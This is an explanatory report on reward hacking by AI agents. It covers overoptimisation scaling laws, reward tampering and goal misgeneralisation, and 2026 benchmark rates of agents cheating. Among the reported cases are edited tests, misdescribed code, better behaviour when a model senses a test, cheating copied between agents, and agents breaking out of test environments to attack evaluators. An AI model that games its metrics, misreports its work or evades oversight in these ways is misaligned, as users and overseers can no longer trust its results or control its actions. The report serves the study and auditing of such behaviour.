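Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Reward models are trained on human preferences to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers in place of humans, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, the proxy, and scored the results with the large one, which they called the gold reward model.

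They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, d measures how far the resulting answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R followed these curves:

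best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is how quickly that benefit wears off.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

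At twice this distance, the entire gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

Here the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a distance of 2, which is reached by picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking from 1,000 would give a lower gold score than picking from 147, although the winning answer would have a higher proxy score. The gain would not disappear until n reached about 24 million, because distance grows very slowly with the number of answers.

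Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before performance declined. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

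The peak also helps identify the mechanism. Independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Fresh feedback can postpone the decline. Suppose the developers divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

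R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The additional gain is βd log k. Under the formula, the peak is also k times as far away and k times as high, which cannot continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to hold only up to some maximum number of stages.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the answers in place of a gold reward model. The curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

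The self-play runs that collapsed in Pu and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that reward and performance still diverge in newer systems, but Pu and colleagues did not test whether Gao and colleagues' formula fits. The formula's constants come from GPT-3 models and a gold reward model that only approximates human judgement, so they are not a sound basis for deciding when to stop training a current agent. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

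### Tampering with the measurement

The boat earned its points under the game's own rules, whereas an agent that tampers alters the process that produces the measurement. At the help desk, an agent can raise the count of closed tickets without tampering by sending hasty answers, but editing the database that stores the count is tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and note that the boundary is imprecise. In one of their examples, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. The robot left the camera and the software intact but changed what the camera recorded.

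A 2021 paper by Everitt, Hutter and others analyses tampering with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. In a simple diagram for the help desk, arrows would run from the agent's actions to the customers' problems, then to the ticket records, and then to the score. Another arrow would run from the scoring rule to the score. If the agent can also edit the records or the rule, the diagram also has an arrow directly from its actions to each one it can edit.

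An agent that plans for the highest score has an incentive to influence anything through which its actions can affect the score. It has an incentive to tamper with the measurement only if it can affect some part of the measurement and doing so changes the quantity it uses to compare plans. Removing the agent's write access breaks the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on how the agent evaluates its plans.

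Suppose the scoring rule gives one point for each full answer. The agent is deciding whether to spend tomorrow answering 50 tickets or rewriting the rule so that all 700 count as closed.

| Plan | Score under the rule in force tomorrow | Score under today's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 50 tickets | 50 | 50 |
| Rewrite the rule and answer nothing | 700 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the score it expects the software to report will rewrite the scoring rule, like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent. An agent that uses today's rule to compare rewriting the rule with answering the tickets will answer the tickets, like their realistic agent. For this second agent, tomorrow's rule doesn't affect the quantity being maximised, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other.

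This remedy protects only the rule. If today's rule counts every record marked "answered", the agent can earn 700 points by marking 700 records without answering anyone. To remove that incentive, the rule would have to depend on the customers' actual situation, which the software can observe only through records. A company can keep the agent from editing the records, but the agent might still mislead the people or programs that write them. If today's rule is bad, an agent that scores by it has a reason to resist correction, just as the realistic agent does.

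Language-model agents pose a further difficulty, because the remedy assumes an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them with an explicit rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour received a high recorded reward. If an agent tampers with the reward during training and the algorithm uses the false figure, training will make tampering more likely, whether or not the agent planned it.

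### The right metric and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct metric. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it happened to run into it. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had learned to reach the end of the level, which matched the intended goal only during training.

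The reward did not encourage this behaviour in the modified levels, because an agent that misses the coin earns nothing. The boat, by contrast, earned a high score for going in circles. Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original metric therefore helps tell the two problems apart. A high score suggests that the metric is faulty, while a low score suggests that the agent has the wrong goal or lacks ability.

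Suppose the company trains its help-desk agent on tickets from a month when a billing fault overcharged thousands of customers. The metric accurately checks each refund against the customer's account. Nearly every customer who complains is owed money, so the agent can score almost perfectly by refunding all of them. After the company repairs the fault, the agent keeps refunding everyone who complains, and its score falls. The training data needed more complaints that did not justify a refund, and a better metric would not have made up for their absence during that month.

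High scores in training cannot distinguish the two goals, because both lead to the same actions there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the coin experiment to illustrate how a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The paper focuses on reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever produces its reward, such as the grader's approval, instead of the task the grader is supposed to assess.

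### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Varying the coin's position during training is the natural remedy for the coin problem, because the agent can no longer succeed just by running to the right. But more varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a model's trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

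A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that each kind of practice task has its own trick for getting a high score, and that the model at first uses that trick in 1 attempt out of 100. It tries to work out what the grader rewards in only 1 attempt out of 10,000, but this strategy works on every task. Training consists of 100 updates, and each update in which a strategy succeeds multiplies that strategy's weight relative to the others by 1.1.

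With one kind of task, the trick and reward-seeking each get 100 updates and grow by a factor of about 13,800, so the trick stays 100 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten kinds of task, each trick gets only ten updates and grows by a factor of 2.6. Reward-seeking still gets 100 updates, so it ends up about 53 times as common as any single trick.

*Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in an earlier toy model. Reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if there was enough additional variety. The boundary between cases where it dominated and cases where it didn't was close to a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of reward-seeking could be offset by multiplying variety by about the same factor.

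But trying to do the task properly also works across environments. In the invented calculation, the same 100 updates would reinforce it if the grader were always right. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only when the grader rewards something other than good work. If that happened in 5 of the 100 updates, reward-seeking would gain a relative factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. A model that began ten times as likely to try to do the task properly as to seek reward would still be about six times as likely to do so at the end. Varied environments explain why general strategies displace narrow tricks, but the accuracy of the graders strongly influences which general strategy becomes most likely.

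Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training might select, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to make training more likely to select good motivations instead. One technique is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit a shortcut so that a model can take it without learning to disobey.

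Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes real models favor their grader over their users or developers. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

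### When an imperfect metric still helps

Companies use imperfect metrics every day and often benefit from them, even though a metric can fail in all the ways described above. In its account of the boat, OpenAI noted that easily measured proxies often work well. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built imperfect reward functions for nine settings. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five of the nine. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell.

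*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, therefore proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy (an existing way of doing the work) and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Suppose the company's staff used to solve 45 problems a day. An agent that closes 70 tickets and solves 50 problems is not reward hacking by this definition, although its score is 20 higher than the number of problems it solved. It would be reward hacking if it closed 100 tickets but solved only 40 problems, because that is fewer than the staff solved.

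The definition also suggests a remedy: pursuing the proxy while staying close to the base policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) reports that this outperformed existing methods in realistic reinforcement-learning settings. Gao and colleagues had less success when they penalized distance from the original model. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier and did not measurably improve it at a given distance, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings. Stopping earlier is still useful if nobody knows where the gold score peaks.

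Feedback can also correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a policy optimal for its repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. The repaired proxy is therefore not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although it may still be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' stricter one. The guarantee is modest, since an agent could satisfy it by only matching the reference policy.

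Whether a result counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that performance is detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent, so falling short of the best possible result need not be harmful. By this standard, an agent that solves 50 problems a day against a target of 70 may be very useful, as long as the company would have solved fewer without it. To measure how bad a detrimental result is, they add a lower reference point, the value of a world whose condition has nothing to do with what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the no-agent baseline, while a catastrophe would undo much of what people had built up.

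The help desk can use its count of closed tickets in the same limited way. The company could raise the daily target in steps and phone a sample of customers at each level.

| Tickets closed per day | Estimated problems solved per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45 |
| 60 | 51 |
| 70 | 52 |
| 80 | 46 |

Going from 50 to 60 closures adds about six solved problems. Going from 60 to 70 adds about one, which is too small a difference to detect with 50 calls at each level. By 80, most of the gain is gone. The company should probably keep the target near 60 and hire help or extend the deadline for the rest. It could not have found this limit from the number of closures, because that number rose at every step.

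## How often agents game their success metric

A company that raises its closure target in steps also needs to know roughly how likely its agent is to game the count. Published rates for agents tested in 2026 range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers define gaming, which tasks they set and what the agent has seen before it starts.

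### What the tests count

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its results, on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or oversteps a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

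GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent.

Each of the 25 scenarios contributes at most 4 percentage points to a model's average. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never elsewhere, would score 0.8 percent, while one that always cheated in a single scenario would score 4 percent. The order of the best models could therefore depend on one scenario. The gap between the best and worst models is too large for that, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. Models from the same developer can also score very differently. Google's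 newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a narrower test in July 2026. Its tasks require a model to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Because the tasks themselves require hacking, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and would reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

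AISI had a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag any attempt to cheat, whether or not it worked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports attempts in 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, with 475 runs for each of the five models. The standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points if the runs are independent, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no sign that more capable models tried to cheat more or less often, and suspects that training methods matter more.

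AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful, since models often cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

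A third set of figures looks much worse, partly because it measures cheating as a share of passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the records of all 1,518 runs. Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of their tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. About 15 percent of baseline runs therefore ended in a pass obtained by cheating, which is 37.1 percent of the passes.

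| Study | What counts | Percentage of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8 to 62.8 |
| AISI | An attempted shortcut outside the task's scope or rules | Runs | 7.8 to 14.1 |
| Kouremetis | A pass that involved cheating | Passes | 37.1 |

The 15 percent is close to AISI's highest figure, but AISI also counts attempts that failed, so the two measure different things. For a company choosing an agent, the share of passes that involved gaming is arguably more useful, because it shows how far to discount a reported success. By this measure, more than a third of the successes in Dreadnode's baseline runs gave no evidence of skill.

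### How clear the rules were

Dreadnode's two other sets of instructions told the models not to cheat. The milder one asked them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look up the answer. The stricter one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Even under the stricter instructions, eight models passed by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Cheating also moved from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

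Since a plain instruction has a large effect, it is unclear what the models understood without it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, examined a test described to the model as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against a leading chess program. OpenAI's Astra model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning. Astra read the file at the start of all five new attempts and did not use the engine in any of them.

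Five runs are few, but chance can hardly explain a change from always to never. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, in which case the original 20 games were partly a misunderstanding. The agent's silence about the engine is evidence against this innocent reading, though it doesn't rule it out. Besides clarifying the task, the definition may have drawn attention to the one rule that mattered, so an agent that already knew what the examiners wanted might have behaved the same way.

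A clear rule against a shortcut helps a test designer tell gaming from misunderstanding, because an agent that reads the rule and still takes the shortcut has not misread the task. For an agent working at a help desk, the rule might be that a ticket counts as closed only when the agent has sent a full answer to the customer's question. Closures that break this rule are gaming, but without the rule, some of them would only reflect a different view of what "closed" means.

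### When the agent expects a test

Telling an agent that its behaviour is being measured can also make it game a metric less often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) compared two versions of a task containing a planted shortcut, identical except that one opened with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it.

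The author calls the findings very tentative. The work took a couple of days and covered only one added line, because such runs are expensive. The author chose the line that seemed most informative from an earlier post, but it was blatant and unlike anything an agent would normally read. The post originally called the model "very, very paranoid", but the author withdrew that description after a reader's comment.

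The line might have led Fable 5.2 to hide a habit, or the model might have inferred from it that nobody wanted the shortcut. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either one makes a low score harder to interpret. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 34 percent of tasks it believes to be real work and 7 percent of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises four out of five benchmark scenarios as tests, it will take shortcuts in about 12 percent of the benchmark but 34 percent of the tasks customers give it. The true difference between real work and tests could be larger, because the model may have taken some of the runs without the line for tests too.

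Fable 5.2 also scored well on a wider benchmark that peralice was developing, cheating in about 10 percent of runs on average, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best. The author at first thought the grader had flagged several of the runs by mistake, because the model's description of its solution sounded honest. On closer reading, the numbers in the description differed from those in the code by enough to misdescribe what the code did. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task with exploitable flaws. The author's impression is that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has mainly improved at avoiding recognisable traps.

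The same difficulty appears in Anthropic's audits, where a judge model reviews evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. The judge found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured rate of gaming for the effect of this awareness.

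Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

### When honest work cannot succeed

Agents also game their metric more often when an honest solution is difficult or unavailable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool operations and allow natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or altering a function that the evaluation depends on. Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses the behaviour only while an honest solution is available. Simple changes to the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 88 percent, without lowering task success.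 These figures imply a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

AISI came across an extreme case by accident. A configuration error had made one of its hacking tasks impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on a service on the open internet to try to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less carefully built system.

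This matters when a company sets targets. The catch-up rule requires 250 closures on the last day from an agent that has never managed more than 50. No honest method will meet that target, and agents have gamed their metrics most in tests where they couldn't succeed honestly. The experiments don't vary a numerical target, so applying their results here is an extrapolation, but I see little reason to expect a help desk agent to behave differently.

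### What agents learn from one another's results

An agent's feedback may include other agents' work. A coding agent reads code its teammates have submitted, and a help-desk agent may search closed tickets to see how others handled a similar request. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of that work involves cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent is one model session, counted once per round. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna.

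The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code tailored to them, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat. Cheating meant naming test inputs in the code, adjusting a value to satisfy the test, or editing the test file. Software flagged suspected cases, and language models confirmed them without being told which condition the agent was in.

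Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Describing how the metric works was enough to make many agents aim for it, even though their instructions still prohibited cheating.

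Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

To test whether a rejected example works as a warning, Vaid kept the cheat the same and varied the verdict attached to it. The results for GPT-5.6-luna in the table come from several experiments, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

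| What the shared record contained | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Honest work only | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat without a label, though agents knew how acceptance worked | 88% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The odds of cheating were 22 times as high when the cheat was accepted as when the same cheat was rejected, reversed or unlabelled. But a rate of 96 percent corresponds to odds of 24 to 1, and dividing these by 22 leaves roughly even odds. About half the agents may therefore still have copied a cheat that nobody had approved.

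The result with the reviewer is the most relevant to real systems, since many of them use a judge model in this way. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. It is less clear how much of this cheating the rejected example caused, because agents with no example to copy cheated at rates from close to zero to 44 percent, depending mainly on what they had read about acceptance.

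Vaid proposes two explanations, which can both be true. The first is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that any cheat, accepted or not, shows agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Similarly, a help desk that keeps a file of improperly closed tickets as a warning might teach its agents how to close tickets improperly. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

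The habit also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents whose record for the first problem showed an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect disappeared. This fits the finding of Arike and colleagues that agents drift largely by continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, and starting a new conversation therefore seems an easy precaution.

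To test how far cheating would spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

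On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating therefore does not always spread, and the network figures come from one problem where it did. In a separate experiment, agents also cheated slightly more when they saw honest teammates fail, so some of the cheating near a cheater may not have come from copying.

In one experiment, warnings were much less effective when they came after the metric had rewarded a shortcut. Of the agents warned about an unlabelled cheat, 20 percent cheated, compared with 82 percent of those given the same warning about an accepted cheat.

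All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass every test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. This design makes the cheating rates high. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the temptation to cheat was the same in each. The ranking of models is less reliable, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

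### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

Counting how often agents take shortcuts doesn't show what they are aiming for. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model aims to satisfy its users or its grader by changing what it believed about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

The researchers trained the belief about the grader's preference into the model's weights, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise a test. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and users favour the opposite. A language model extracted the facts of that world and expanded them into documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, with about 4,600 for each party's preference. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second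 copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models responded, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

For any feature f, such as a compact way of writing a loop, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

where R is the share of outputs that contain f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the parties against each other is essential. In preliminary tests that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing, and the measure failed. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party each, and the comparison identified the right one on short programming tasks.

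They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish the work only by breaking that promise. This time the opposing party was OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
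|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished and a grader that wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise in 9 percent of cases. It would have done very well on an ordinary honesty test. But when the beliefs were reversed, so that the grader wanted the task finished and the leadership wanted honesty, the same model broke its promise nearly every time.

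The model's tendency to side with the grader on harmless coding-style choices, averaged over 14 evaluations, also rose during training. Comparisons between parties other than the grader changed relatively little, which suggests that training had not just made the model more responsive to any new belief. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, a version trained to reward-hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 points for the unmodified version.

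These figures come from versions of o3 taken from one training run without safety training, not from the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the documents themselves affected behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they talked so much about honesty. In a separate study on another model, Olmo 3, vigji did not find the effect, so it is unclear how general it is. But the experiment does offer an explanation for the sensitivity that peralice saw, since a model that tracks what its grader rewards should behave better when it learns that the grader is measuring its behaviour.

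### What users report

Tests place agents in situations that researchers chose. The largest public source considered here on ordinary use is a collection of complaints, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. It contains 3,607 incidents from public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, and an incident can belong to more than one.

| Category | Share of all incidents | Number |
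|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17% | 622 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 9% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 7% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1% | 45 |

The remaining categories are smaller than metric spoofing. The project's write-up of the same title calls the whole collection reward hacking because it attributes all such behaviour to training that rewards high scores. But an agent that deletes files because it is too eager to finish has caused harm without necessarily raising any metric. The labels support a much smaller count. The last three headings cover at most 349 incidents, or just under 10 percent, and fewer if any incident appears under more than one of them.

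Nobody verified the incident reports. The classifier rated 79 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor, 17 percent as significant, and 3.4 percent (121 incidents) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

The collection can't show how often agents game their metrics because nobody knows how many tasks they performed. Its 217 cases of reward hacking would be about 2 percent of 10,000 tasks, but a negligible share of a billion. The reports also overrepresent dramatic failures and software whose users frequent the forums where people post, mainly programmers. Users notice a deleted folder, but they don't report an agent that games its metric well enough to satisfy them, so the collection probably understates how common reward hacking is relative to destructive actions.

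Agents can cause damage outside a test while they are still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### From a test score to a forecast

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs on Gray Swan's scenarios, about 30 percent of runs on peralice's benchmark, and none of the 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. All three figures may be accurate, because an agent's rate of gaming varies from job to job. A company that wants a forecast needs to estimate both how often its own work offers a shortcut and how often the agent takes one.

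Suppose an agent could close 5 percent of the help desk's 700 tickets, or 35, without solving the problem and without anyone noticing. If it took 7 percent of these opportunities, the rate for GPT-5.6-luna working alone, it would game two or three tickets. At 94 percent, the rate for the same model after it had seen an accepted cheat, it would game 33. Rates from faulty programming tests won't carry over exactly to customer service, but the number of gamed tickets could depend heavily on what the agent finds in the ticket history.

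The 5 percent is invented, and none of the studies provides a real figure because they all built the opportunity to game the metric into the task. The company could estimate the figure by checking, for a random sample of its own tickets, whether the software would have accepted a closure that left the customer's problem unsolved.

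## Checking a goal-adjusting agent before trusting it

An audit can show whether a company's own agent has gamed its success metric, if the company prepares for it before the agent starts work. Published rates of gaming can't show this. The company writes down the intended outcome, records every goal revision, compares the success metric with a held-out measure, inspects the cases where the two disagree, and then decides whether to continue, roll back or stop.

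### Auditing ten days at the help desk

The company should state the intended outcome in a form that somebody can check without asking the agent. "The customer's problem is gone and she does not contact us about it again within seven days" is better than "good service". The company should do this before the agent handles its first ticket, because once the number of closed tickets has risen for ten days, it will be tempting to decide that closing tickets was the goal.

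The log should record each target and the reason for changing it, along with every change to a subgoal or the counting rule and who approved it. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. Park and Choi, who compared an outside evaluator with the agent's own report, also recommend append-only records. They base this recommendation on the web service they observed, and their experiment did not test it.

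Suppose the agent closes 50 tickets a day for five days and 80 a day for the next five. Staff phone a random sample of customers from each period. Neither the agent nor anyone choosing between versions of it uses the answers.

| | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed per day | 50 | 80 |
| Audited share truly solved | 90% | 50% |
| Problems solved per day | 45 | 40 |
| Tickets closed without a solution per day | 5 | 40 |

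The success metric rose 60 percent while the intended outcome fell 11 percent. On the tenth evening, the software reported 650 of 700 tickets closed, but only 425 customers' problems had been solved.

With 50 calls for each period, the 40-point fall in the share solved has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. The fall from 45 to 40 solved problems a day has a standard error of about 6, so the company can't be sure that the agent solves fewer problems than before. It can still reject the apparent improvement, because 80 closures a day would have meant 72 solved problems at the old share, and the agent surely doesn't solve that many. Confirming the small fall would take about 160 calls for each period, or calls to roughly half of the 650 customers.

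Next, staff look for the tickets that account for the gap between closures and problems solved. Suppose password resets make up 25 closures a day in both periods, and the agent solves nearly all of them. Closures of other tickets rose from 25 to 55 a day, while the number solved fell from 21 to 16. Staff read the conversations and find that since the sixth day the agent has answered these customers with a link to a help page and closed the ticket. The company should also consider innocent explanations, such as the agent having left the hardest tickets until last. That could explain why it solved a lower share of these tickets, but hardly why it closed more than twice as many.

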